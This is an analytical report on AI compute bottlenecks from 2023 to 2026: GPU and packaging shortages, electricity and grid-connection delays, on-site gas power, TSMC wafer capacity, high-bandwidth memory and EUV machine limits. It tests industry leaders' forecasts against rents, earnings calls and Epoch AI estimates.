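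OpenAI was still short of chips two years later. "We have better models, and we just can't offer them," Altman said in August 2025, blaming a lack of capacity (Fortune, 2025). His complaint was again about serving models, since OpenAI had already trained the ones it couldn't offer. H100 rents were then near their lowest point, and OpenAI had far more computing power than in 2023. But OpenAI could always use more chips to train a larger model or serve more users, so Altman could truthfully have said he was short of GPUs at almost any time.

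### The verdict on the three tests

GPUs were scarce in 2023, as Altman and Musk said, and Liu was right that packaging was the main reason. Queues are better evidence of the shortage than prices. Contract rents for H100s fell slightly during 2023, from $2.70–3.40 in the first half to $2.65–3.30 in the second, even though buyers found the chips hardest to get then. Nvidia mostly chose who would get the chips instead of raising prices until demand fell to match supply.

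Liu's forecast was wrong about TSMC's packaging lines, though the 2023 shortage of H100s eased within the 18 months he had predicted. Altman had given dates for several plans. OpenAI delivered a cheaper GPT-4 and a longer context window in 2023, as he had said it would, but fine-tuning for GPT-4, due the same year, was still experimental that November. Image input, planned for 2024, came almost two months early. Musk gave no date. Suppliers could easily repeat Liu's mistake, because predicting when a shortage will end also means predicting demand, and they may know little more about demand than anyone else.

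The shortage delayed OpenAI's services for several months in 2023. GPUs were probably the main thing holding those services back, since OpenAI already had the models and customers waiting for them. Growth in the largest training runs did not visibly slow. Altman was right about the delays he described, but a forecaster who took his claim as a sign that more capable models would be delayed too would have been wrong.

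## 2024–2026: electricity

In April 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the shortage of GPUs was easing and that energy would be the next obstacle. He said companies would run into energy limits before they decided that further investment was no longer worthwhile. The heads of OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia have all made similar claims, though they did not all mean the same shortage when they talked about "power" or "energy".

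Power plants generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it across the country, and large devices called transformers convert it to a usable voltage. The data center then distributes it to the chips and removes the heat they give off. A shortage at any of these stages can leave chips idle. A gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. American power plants produced an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and could have produced about 1,200 if all had run at full power.

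### What each speaker meant by power

At Davos in January 2024, Sam Altman said that AI would use far more power than people expected and that "there's no way to get there without a breakthrough" in generating electricity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough* (2024). He had in mind nuclear fusion, or much cheaper solar power with storage. In Bloomberg's *Altman Says We Still Don't Know How Much Energy AI Will Need* (2024), he said that demand from AI would force investment in new technologies, "none of which are the ones that are burning carbon". Altman had put $375 million of his own money into the fusion company Helion in 2021 (Dastin, 2024).

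The next month Elon Musk told the Bosch Connected World conference that the constraints on AI were "very predictable". He said chips had been short a year earlier and transformers would be short next, followed by electricity. According to New Atlas' *Elon Musk*, he thought that in 2025 companies would be unable to find enough electricity "to run all the chips". He based this on his claim that the AI computing power coming online was growing tenfold every six months, or a hundredfold a year. Epoch AI later estimated that the world's stock of AI computing power was only roughly tripling each year.

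Zuckerberg meant the many years it takes to get government permits for large power plants and their transmission lines, and to build them. Meta would probably build bigger clusters "if we could get the energy to do it", he said, and when Patel asked whether more money would solve the problem, he answered that the limit was time. He said that many data centers then used 50 or 100 megawatts, and that someone would eventually build one that used a gigawatt, but not in 2025. Meta had also lost time in late 2022, when it scrapped data centers already under development to redesign them for AI, according to Data Center Dynamics.

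In November 2025, a podcast host asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, whether he agreed with Nvidia's Jensen Huang that there was no chance of a surplus of computing power in the next two to three years, according to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*. Nadella replied that the biggest issue was power, by which he meant "the ability to get the builds done fast enough close to power". Without that, he said, a company might have chips in inventory that it could not plug in, and this was his problem at the time. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* also quotes him saying he lacked "warm shells", which are finished buildings with electricity and water already connected. Slow construction could cause that shortage as easily as a lack of power plants. Nadella's answer also suited Microsoft, because investors worried about a surplus would have been glad to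 hear that customers were waiting for buildings.

At Davos in January 2026, Musk said that electrical power was the limiting factor, by which he meant generation. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said chip production was rising exponentially while the supply of electricity was growing by a few percent a year. He made an exception for China, which he said was installing over 1,000 gigawatts of solar panels a year. That number looks closer to China's total than to one year's installations. *Elon Musk warns the U.S. could soon be producing more chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a tracker that puts Chinese solar at about 1,118 gigawatts, including unfinished projects.

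In a February 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, Musk traced the shortage to the turbines that new gas power plants need. He said the limiting factor was the turbines' blades and vanes, which only a very specialized casting process can make.

| Speaker | What was short | When |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2024 | New kinds of power generation | No date |
| Musk, February 2024 | Transformers, then electricity | Electricity in 2025 |
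| Zuckerberg, April 2024 | Permits, power plants and transmission lines | No one-gigawatt data center in 2025 |
| Nadella, November 2025 | Finished buildings with power | Already |
| Musk, January 2026 | Power generation outside China | Perhaps by the end of 2026 |
| Musk, February 2026 | Blades and vanes for gas turbines | Already |

Equipment makers, chipmakers and land developers also benefit from talk of a power shortage because they can use it to persuade customers to order more, according to Kann's *Who benefits from the AI power bottleneck?* Industry forecasts of demand were high as well. Ami Badani of the chip designer Arm said in April 2024 that AI could use a quarter of all American electricity by 2030 (Fortune, 2024). American data centers of every kind used 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*. That is an average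 of about 21 gigawatts, or a little over 4% of the country's electricity output.

### How independent analysts compared four limits

In August 2024 Epoch AI published a study of whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It examined electricity, chips, data and communication delays as possible limits. For each one, the researchers projected the total supply in 2030, estimated how much a single developer could use, and calculated the largest training run this would allow. The limit that allowed the smallest run would probably be reached first.

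Their electricity estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 needed about 1,700 watts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so the cluster needed about 27 megawatts. If the trend continued, the largest run of 2030 would use 5,000 times as many calculations as Llama. The researchers expected better chips to cut the power needed to a quarter and less precise arithmetic to halve it again. They also expected training to last three times as long. Together these changes would divide the power needed by 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

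The researchers estimated that one site could probably supply 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and that a developer could get more by spreading a training run over several sites. They expected the capacity of American data centers to grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90, with 60 going to other uses and 30 to AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and used 80% of its share for one run, that run would have about 8 gigawatts.

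| Limit | What one developer could use by 2030 | Largest training run, in calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ |
| Electricity across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Communication delays | Not a quantity that a developer buys | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² |

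Communication delays limit training because training is a long series of updates, and each update has to wait for the one before it. Developers can process more text in each update, but beyond a certain amount the extra text teaches the model little.

The ranges overlap so much that Epoch AI's ranking, with electricity the first limit and chips the second, is only a best guess. The ranking also depends on a cautious assumption that electricity for data centers would grow only as fast as utilities and outside analysts were already forecasting, about 15% a year. For chips, Epoch AI used manufacturers' recent growth and expansion plans, which implied increases of 30% to 100% a year. It acknowledged that a developer willing to pay for new power plants could get much more electricity with three to five years' notice.

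Data centers have since grown faster than the study assumed. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the world's AI data centers at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, as much as the study expected for AI in the United States alone in 2030. SemiAnalysis researchers expect American data centers of all kinds to add 21 gigawatts in 2026 (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026, *US Grid Constraints*), while the study allowed for 50 gigawatts of growth over the whole period to 2030. Chips have also become more efficient by about 40% a year, instead of the 28% the study assumed. If that continues, the 2030 training run would need roughly 3 gigawatts instead of 6.

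The study's main forecast, that a training run of 2×10²⁹ calculations would probably be possible by 2030, therefore looks sound so far. Training Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ calculations in 2025. A run 400 times larger by the end of 2030 would require growth of just under threefold a year, well below the recent rate.

### Why a grid connection takes so long

American electricity use hardly grew between 2005 and 2023, so utilities and their suppliers had little reason to expand. When data centers began asking for power, the country had plenty of generating capacity for most hours of the year but could not connect new customers quickly. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) identifies the connection as the main problem. The median wait to connect a new power plant to the grid rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

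Before an operator connects anything large, its engineers simulate how the new plant or customer would change the flow of power at peak demand. If a line would overload, the utility has to upgrade it first. Operators mostly handle requests in the order they arrive, and when one project drops out, the engineers may have to redo the studies for the projects behind it. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000.

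The queues for grid connections exaggerate demand, much as orders for GPUs did in 2023. In October 2025, data centers were asking for 143.5 gigawatts from the main Texas grid, where record demand from all customers was 85.9 gigawatts. Some developers apply before they have customers, and some apply for the same project in several places because they expect a long wait.

Equipment deliveries have also slowed. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that gas turbines, and the transformers that connect power plants to the grid, now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* gives four to five years for transformers, up from 24 to 30 months. The two sources give different starting points, but in both the wait has roughly doubled, so Musk was right in 2024 that transformers would be hard to get.

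Generation is scarce too, at least in some regions. PJM, which runs the largest American grid, holds auctions in which it pays power plant owners to be available when demand is highest. The cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year. For 2027–28, the auction bought about 134.5 gigawatts, some 6.5 gigawatts less than PJM needed to meet its safety margin. Slow connections account for part of the high price. Works in Progress cites an estimate that the $14.7 billion would have been 63% lower if PJM had connected 30% of the renewable projects that had been stuck in its queue for years.

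Speeding up the queue would not be enough. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that about 57 gigawatts of projects had passed PJM's studies and had signed or been offered connection agreements. Since 2020, developers with signed agreements have abandoned another 24 gigawatts. Some could not get permits, and others could not get equipment or loans.

### Why companies build their own power plants

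A data center can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating electricity on site. Elon Musk, who has warned more than once that AI would run out of electricity, got around the shortage this way at his own company, xAI. When xAI opened its first large data center in Memphis in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so it installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. After the utility upgraded the connection, xAI planned to keep the generators for emergencies.

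This kind of power costs more than grid power, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a gas power plant costs about $900 per kilowatt to build, or about $2,500 with carbon capture. H100s cost about $17,000 per kilowatt they used. Paying for the more expensive plant and its fuel would therefore add only about 20% to a developer's hardware costs. Epoch AI expected that figure to reach 40% by 2030, because chips' performance per dollar is improving faster than their performance per watt, so a dollar's worth of chips will need more electricity each year.

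On-site plants have turned out to be more expensive than that. A plant for a data center with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment and no grid connection typically costs about $5 billion, according to Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* They estimate that an AI company can bring in $100 billion a year by selling access to its models on that gigawatt, and keep more than 90% after the direct costs of providing the service. On those figures, the plant would pay for itself in about 20 days.

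That revenue figure is probably too high for most sites. Three months earlier, another SemiAnalysis article had put the implied revenue at "tens of billions" of dollars per gigawatt. The estimate also assumes that customers will buy everything the chips produce, and a data center used for training earns nothing directly.

But the argument holds even if revenue is much lower. Suppose a gigawatt brings in only $20 billion a year, with 90% left after direct costs. The company then loses about $1.5 billion for each month the site is idle, so a $5 billion power plant is worth buying if it opens the data center a little over three months sooner. Utilities that promised power for 2027 have since told developers to wait until 2029, a two-year delay that would cost $36 billion on the same assumptions. The chips would also lose value while they sat unused, as H100s did when newer models came out.

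AI companies have made on-site power cheaper by accepting more interruptions. Data centers used to aim to run 99.999% of the time ("five nines"), which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Meta designs many of its AI data centers without backup generators and aims for 99%, which allows more than three and a half days. Backup generators cost about $1 million per megawatt, so leaving them out saves about $1 billion at a one-gigawatt site.

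### How far on-site power has come

On-site power has grown quickly, though mostly in unfilled orders. Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis counted 75 gigawatts of binding orders for equipment to power AI data centers on site, about 20 gigawatts of it ordered in the second quarter of 2026. They expected only about 3 gigawatts of American computing equipment to run on such power by the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis sells its energy data to investors and suppliers, so it has a reason to make the market sound large, but its researchers left out announcements without a firm order.

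The turbine blades and vanes that Musk named in February mattered less than he suggested, because buyers found other machines. Many now use reciprocating engines, which burn gas in cylinders as a car engine does. In September 2026 OpenAI was about to open a site in Shackelford County, Texas, with more than 500 engines of 4.25 megawatts each, or over 2.1 gigawatts in total. The computing equipment needs 1.4 gigawatts, but the site must also run its cooling and cannot draw on the grid when engines fail. Other developers have ordered fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. The number of manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers rose from 12 to 22 in a year. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues concluded that the shortage of large turbines had been far easier to overcome than many people feared.

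Permits have been a harder problem. A gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides usually needs a full federal review, and even the fastest states can take a year or more to issue an air permit. Some companies choose sites where permits are easier to get. xAI built its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border and put the power plant in Mississippi. The state let xAI run the turbines for up to a year without an air permit because it considered them temporary, and in March 2026 it approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 gigawatts of capacity. Opponents are challenging the exemption in federal court.

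Some plants also need a new pipeline. Oracle's Project Jupiter, a site for 1.3 gigawatts of computing equipment, has had trouble with its pipeline and permits. It switched to fuel cells to reduce pollution.

Smaller developers may be unable to start. A developer once needed only a few million dollars to reserve a grid connection, but now needs billions for a power plant. Lenders want a signed customer before they lend, and customers want a credible schedule before they sign. The developer can't offer that schedule without paying deposits on equipment, and it needs the lenders' money for the deposits. Microsoft and OpenAI can get past this problem more easily than a start-up can, so the power shortage, like the GPU shortage of 2023, mainly hurts companies with less money.

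### Whether money can solve it

One reason to think the grid still limits data center growth is that it serves most American data centers today. Most sites that generate their own power also plan to connect to it later, because grid electricity is usually cheaper and more reliable. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the country to add only about 15 gigawatts of dependable capacity a year for all customers. They forecast that data centers alone will add 21 gigawatts of demand in 2026 and 84 by 2030, which would use up the grid's spare capacity by 2027.

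Solar panels and batteries will not close that gap as easily as Musk suggested. Developers are adding more than 20 gigawatts of each every year, but grid operators count only the part they can rely on when supply is tightest. All solar panels in a region stop producing power at about the same time in the evening, so each new one helps less than the last. A four-hour battery helps with a four-hour shortage, but once a grid has enough of these batteries, the remaining danger is a longer shortage.

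New transmission lines typically take about ten years, according to Epoch AI, and even a rich customer can do little to speed them up. NYU DRI reports that the utility AEP paused all new data center connections in Ohio because its grid could not absorb them, and that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of data center capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. SemiAnalysis rejects such figures as exaggerated, and its forecast of 21 gigawatts for the year is meant to allow for delays. A project that opens six months late still adds its full capacity, unlike a cancelled one.

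The argument that money can solve the shortage rests on data centers being worth far more than their electricity. OpenAI's main site, a 1.2-gigawatt data center in Abilene, Texas, should cost well over $40 billion. At $5 billion a gigawatt, a power plant for it would cost about $6 billion, at most 15% as much as the site, so the project would probably go ahead even if the plant's price doubled. The United States has also built power plants quickly before, adding an average of 25 gigawatts of gas power a year between 2000 and 2010. The think tank IFP judged on-site power the most viable way to build 5-gigawatt clusters. Anthropic expected American AI to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, and buyers have already placed binding orders for more on-site capacity than that, although some of those projects will fail.

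Existing power plants could also supply more electricity. In Texas, 42% of generating capacity went unused for half of 2024, because the grid has to be large enough for a few hours of peak demand each year. A data center that switched off or used its own generators during those hours could run on the spare capacity for the rest of the year. Texas regulators have approved two arrangements under which data centers next to power plants must cut their use, or switch to backup power, within 30 minutes of an order from the grid operator.

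The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, objected that flat electricity supply is a policy choice the country could change. In December 2025, sixteen months after Epoch AI's study had put electricity first, four of its researchers argued in an article that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

Much of the disagreement is about how much time a buyer has. A company that needs a gigawatt next month may be unable to get it at any price. With two or three years' notice, a rich company can order engines, find a state that issues permits quickly and build its own plant. The evidence so far suggests that the largest AI companies can solve the shortage with money. The 75 gigawatts of orders will be a much harder test of that than the roughly 3 gigawatts expected to be running by the end of 2026.

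### The verdict on the three tests

Whether electricity was scarce depends on which kind of shortage the speaker meant. In early 2024, when Altman and Musk first warned of a shortage, the United States had enough generating capacity for its data centers, but new connections took years and transformers were slow to arrive. Zuckerberg described these delays most accurately. Nadella's claim about a shortage of finished buildings deserves more weight than a forecast because he knew what Microsoft had in its warehouses. By 2026 generating capacity was also short, at least in the region served by the grid operator PJM.

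Musk's forecast for 2025 was mostly wrong. Nadella's complaint that year concerned only Microsoft's buildings. A worldwide shortage of electricity would have raised rents for the chips that did have power, but H100 rents fell until that autumn. Musk's forecast for 2026 is harder to judge, because shortages of chips and of electricity both make working GPUs scarce, and companies rarely disclose how many chips they have in storage. Rents rose sharply in early 2026, but TSMC's customers were still asking for more chips, which they would have had little reason to do if they couldn't turn on the ones they had.

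Zuckerberg was right that nobody would finish a one-gigawatt data center in 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI's site in Abilene still had only 0.3 gigawatts running. Altman gave no date for the breakthrough he thought necessary, but AI data centers have reached tens of gigawatts in total without fusion, and his company chose gas engines for its site in Shackelford County. It is too early to judge Epoch AI's forecast for 2030, though its researchers underestimated how fast data centers would grow.

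The electricity shortage did not visibly slow AI. Training compute for frontier language models kept growing about fivefold a year, and the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The shortage delayed particular sites and raised their cost, and AI companies might have grown even faster with unlimited electricity. Zuckerberg and Nadella were right about the delays they faced, but electricity has so far affected where companies build and what they pay more than how quickly AI improves.

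## 2026: chip factories and memory

By late 2025 Nadella and Musk were naming electricity as the limit, but TSMC's cloud customers were telling it that they were short of its chips. On the company's earnings call of January 15, 2026, a Citigroup analyst asked C.C. Wei whether data centers would have enough power for all the chips he planned to make. Wei replied that he worried first about electricity in Taiwan, because his own factories need it. He then said the cloud companies had told him that they had planned their power long ago and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

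That was second-hand, but Wei gave his own opinion later in the call, when a Goldman Sachs analyst asked how many gigawatts of AI chips TSMC's forecast would support. "Still the bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption. Not yet," he said. TSMC had looked at the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems and found no problem. He did not say how many gigawatts the forecast would support, and said he was more interested in how much money TSMC could make from each one.

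Wei was talking about the processors themselves. In 2023 he had said that TSMC could make plenty of them and was short only of packaging. Since then, AI chips had moved to TSMC's newer production processes, called 5-nanometer, 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer (smaller numbers are newer). The best phone and PC chips use the same processes, and by 2026 TSMC could not make enough chips for everyone.

### The same answer on four calls

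Analysts asked Wei about the shortage every quarter, and he became less hopeful each time.

| Call in 2026 | Wei on supply | Forecast growth in TSMC's 2026 revenue | 2026 capital budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 15 | Very tight; he hopes the gap will narrow in 2028–2029 | close to 30% | $52–56 billion |
| April 16 | Will stay very tight | above 30% | high end of $52–56 billion |
| July 16 | The gap is "so big"; packaging is limiting customers | slightly above 40% | $60–64 billion |
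| October 15 | The gap is still large | about 44% | $60–64 billion |

On TSMC's April earnings call (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), a JPMorgan analyst asked twice when supply would catch up. Wei gave no date. He said only that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output. He also announced three new 3-nanometer factories, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. This was a change of plan for TSMC, which normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target. In June he told reporters, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck," as quoted by Wang (2026) in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*.

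Accounts of the October call differ on TSMC's supply outlook. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, reports that TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026. But 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reports Wei saying that he could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC kept building. The second statement is probably more reliable, since Mark Liu had already misjudged demand in his 2023 forecast.

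TSMC seems to have learned from the inflated orders of earlier shortages. Wei said in July that he believed every customer was telling him the truth about its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Each customer's chief executive plans to win a large share of the market, and they can't all succeed, so TSMC cuts their combined demand down to its own estimate. He also said in *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that TSMC checks the progress of data centers to make sure its chips won't sit in storage. By October it had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supplies at American sites. The teams' reports were good, according to 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*.

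Those visits are useful evidence against Musk's warning that unpowered chips would pile up by the end of 2026, since TSMC would lose a lot of money if it built factories for chips that nobody could power. But TSMC published no figures from the visits, and it was speaking to investors who wanted reassurance.

Wei also gains from a shortage. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that people in the supply chain saw the October call as TSMC asserting its bargaining power. But TSMC's capital budget is a reason to believe him. In January, Wei told analysts that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that spending so much carelessly would be a disaster for the company. In July he raised the budget by about $8 billion.

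### Where the shortage came from

TSMC spent about $30.3 billion on factories and equipment in 2023, $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. Its spending therefore fell slightly in 2024, the year its revenue from AI chips more than tripled. A factory takes two to three years to build, so TSMC's capacity in 2026 depended largely on decisions it made in 2023 and 2024, when it expected AI chip revenue to grow by about 50% a year. Wei said the larger 2026 budget would contribute almost nothing that year and only a little in 2027.

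The shortage may already have reduced TSMC's sales in 2025. Wei had forecast that AI chip revenue would double that year, but it grew by somewhere between 50% and 80%, from close to 15% of about $90 billion in total revenue in 2024 to a high-teens percentage of $122 billion in 2025. The growth figure is rough because those shares are rounded and TSMC may not have counted exactly the same chips in both years. But a company with more orders than it can fill usually misses a sales forecast because it could not make enough.

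Even so, TSMC produced much more in 2026 than it had expected. Between January and October its forecast of revenue growth rose from close to 30% to about 44%, a difference of about $17 billion. It got the extra output from its existing factories by running them harder, converting 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer work and moving jobs between processes. Higher prices account for part of the revenue increase. One analyst estimated that TSMC's average price per wafer had risen by about 20% in each of the previous two years, mostly because newer processes cost more.

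It also gave more of its output to AI. Revenue from its high-performance computing business, which includes AI chips, other processors and networking chips, rose from about $18.5 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 to $31.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Smartphone revenue fell from about $10.8 billion to $9.8 billion over the same period, though phone sales vary with the season.

TSMC can't repeat this shift many times. According to 박, TSMC said its total capacity has historically grown by only a mid- to high-single-digit percentage a year. High-performance computing already made up 68% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If it took over the rest of TSMC's production, high-performance computing revenue would rise by a little under half. After that, faster growth would have to come from new factories, higher prices or better chips.

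Some of the new demand is for general-purpose processors (CPUs) rather than GPUs, because AI agents need them to run the ordinary software they use for long tasks. TSMC makes nearly all kinds of CPU on the same production lines as GPUs, and Wei said in July that the company was working with its customers to divide wafers between the two in the right proportions.

### Packaging again

In July Wei said packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". An analyst had asked about EMIB, Intel's rival packaging method. Wei welcomed it, saying that every chip Intel packaged would help TSMC sell more wafers.

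Wei's answer makes sense only if some customers could get wafers but not the packaging to go with them. If wafers had been the only limit, as he had suggested in January, extra packaging at Intel would not have let TSMC sell more of them. The main limit may have moved from wafers to packaging within six months, or it may have differed between customers all along. Wei still called silicon the bottleneck in a broad sense, and he was right if that includes packaging, but a company deciding where to invest would need to know whether the limit was wafers or packaging.

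TSMC is treating both as short. Packaging rose from about 8% of its revenue in 2024 to a little over 10% in 2025, and the company expected a percentage in the low teens in 2026. Packaging, testing and a few smaller items now get between 10% and 20% of its capital budget. Packaging used to get less than 10%.

### Why AI memory uses up so much factory space

Memory became the third shortage. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's working memory, which computers and phones use to hold data while they run. They make high-bandwidth memory for AI chips from the same wafers in the same factories. Micron has said that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as many wafers as the same amount of ordinary memory.

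A high-bandwidth memory chip needs thousands of vertical connections through the silicon, plus extra circuits to move data quickly, and these take up area that could otherwise store data. The manufacturer also has to grind the chips very thin and stack them, and a single faulty layer can ruin the stack. If each of 12 layers had a 98% chance of going on correctly, only about 78% of the stacks would work.

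This has a large effect on other memory buyers. Suppose a memory company moves 10% of its wafers from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory. Its output of ordinary memory falls by 10%, but it takes three wafers of high-bandwidth memory to match the output of one ordinary wafer, so the company gains high-bandwidth memory equal to only 3.3% of its old output. Total output drops by nearly 7%, and phone and PC makers bid against each other for the ordinary memory that remains.

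TSMC's calls are a good source of evidence for this, because the company doesn't sell memory and some of its customers were suffering from the price. In January Wei expected almost no growth in unit sales of PCs and phones in 2026 because memory had become so expensive. In April he reported a somewhat softer market for the cheaper models. In July he said he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, meaning that $100 of sales cost $14 to produce. TSMC's own margin that quarter was 67.7%, which is very high for a manufacturer. He said TSMC would not suddenly raise its prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive it.

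Memory makers let prices rise until some buyers gave up. TSMC raised its prices only moderately and rationed its output, as Nvidia had done with GPUs in 2023, so its prices understate the processor shortage.

Micron said in December 2025 that it expected memory supply to stay tight beyond 2026. Two months later Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that memory makers had told him to expect no relief until 2028. Memory makers profit from such warnings, because customers who expect a long shortage sign long contracts at high prices. Intel does not, because expensive memory reduces sales of PCs and therefore of Intel's processors, but Tan was mostly repeating what the memory makers had told him.

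New memory factories also take years to build. The shortages of memory and chip-factory capacity are partly linked, because the bottom layer of some high-bandwidth memory stacks is a processor-like chip that TSMC makes on its 3-nanometer lines.

### Patel's ceiling for 2030

In March 2026 Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, ranked logic chips (the processors) and memory ahead of electricity as limits on the growth of AI computing power. His ranking is consistent with Wei's view and with SemiAnalysis's finding that data centers could build their own power plants. He forecast that by 2030 the main limit would be the machines that print the most advanced chips.

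Factories build chips in layers, printing each layer's pattern onto a wafer with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it. Each machine costs hundreds of millions of dollars and contains parts from suppliers that are slow to expand.

Dylan Patel estimated that it takes about 3.5 of these machines to produce the chips for one gigawatt of data centers in a year. A machine that prints 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time would make about 590,000 exposures a year, so 3.5 machines would make about two million. Each wafer goes through many times, at least once for every fine layer, and both processors and modern memory need such layers.

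The machines last for years, so the total number in the world limits how many gigawatts' worth of chips factories can make each year. Adding 100 gigawatts of AI data centers in a year, more than three times what the world had at the end of 2025, would take the full output of 350 machines, leaving none of it for phones or PCs. ASML can't simply double its production of the machines if demand jumps, even though money is plentiful. At $300 million each, the 3.5 machines needed per gigawatt would cost about $1 billion, compared with tens of billions for a one-gigawatt data center.

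The ratio is based on gigawatts, and AI chips have been doing about 40% more calculations per watt each year, so computing power can still grow rapidly with a fixed number of gigawatts. Wei noted that each of Nvidia's recent generations had doubled or tripled the performance of the last. The ratio itself could also change. TSMC plans to start using a sharper type of printing machine in 2030, which can replace several exposures with one for the finest layers. But newer chips may need more fine layers, which would raise the ratio.

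TSMC's remarks during 2026 weakly support the forecast. In July its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said the company foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion and worked with equipment suppliers well in advance. In October he acknowledged that equipment supply was tight. According to an analyst on that July's call, ASML had announced that month that it would expand its capacity for 2028, so ASML itself expected buyers to want more machines.

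SemiAnalysis sells research on which part of the supply chain will be scarce next, so it benefits from forecasting that the shortage will move. The forecast may still be correct. Dylan Patel's ranking and the best-known record of GPU rental prices both come from SemiAnalysis, so they should not count as two independent sources.

### What rents and chip sales show

After falling for two years, the one-year H100 rents that SemiAnalysis tracks rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, to $2.35 an hour. The transaction index that EconoTimes cited in mid-October 2026 was $2.74. The two sources may cover different mixes of contracts, so comparing them can't show exactly how much rents rose after March, but rents had clearly not fallen back to their October 2025 level.

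A shortage of powered buildings could also have raised rents, but memory prices help to separate the two explanations. If chips had been piling up in warehouses for lack of electricity, cloud companies would have slowed their orders, memory makers would have struggled to keep their margins at 86%, and TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing would not have grown by about 70% in nine months. On this evidence, chips and memory held back the industry as a whole more than electricity did in 2026, even if Microsoft or another company had the opposite problem.

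Total supply was still growing quickly. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

The slowdown came before the 2026 shortage, so the shortage didn't cause it. The rate then stayed about the same through mid-2026. Part of the reason for the slowdown must be that few companies bought AI chips before ChatGPT, so the first large orders multiplied a small number. Another part may be that TSMC was short of packaging capacity throughout 2024.

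Chip designers seem to contribute about as much to the growth in AI computing power as factories do, which would explain how it can grow so fast when factories expand so slowly. In January TSMC expected its revenue from AI chips to grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year between 2024 and 2029. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year while TSMC's revenue from making it grows about 1.57-fold, each dollar spent at TSMC has to buy about 60% more computing power every year. The comparison is rough, because Wei said in July that the growth would be "stronger and stronger and stronger" than the January figure. If chip designers' improvements slowed, the shortage of factory capacity would become much more serious.

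### Money as the rival explanation

Growth in AI chip sales could also slow because buyers stop wanting to pay for more chips. Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that longer lead times and uncertain returns would together slow the growth of computing power. Neither would do so alone, because a company that is sure of its profits can order several years ahead, and a company with short lead times can expand a little, check whether that was profitable and order again.

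Suppose an unsure company triples its computing power at each step and waits for the results before paying for the next step. If each step takes a year, its computing power triples every year. If larger projects stretch each step to two years, growth drops to about 1.7-fold a year, even though the company is just as ambitious and can buy every chip it wants.

TSMC behaves rather like that company. It builds less capacity than its customers say they need, because a factory ordered now will open in two or three years and nobody knows how much AI will be earning by then. When an analyst asked in January whether the boom could last three to five years, Wei said, "I do not know", then added that AI demand looked endless to him. So some of the silicon shortage that customers experience comes from TSMC's financial caution.

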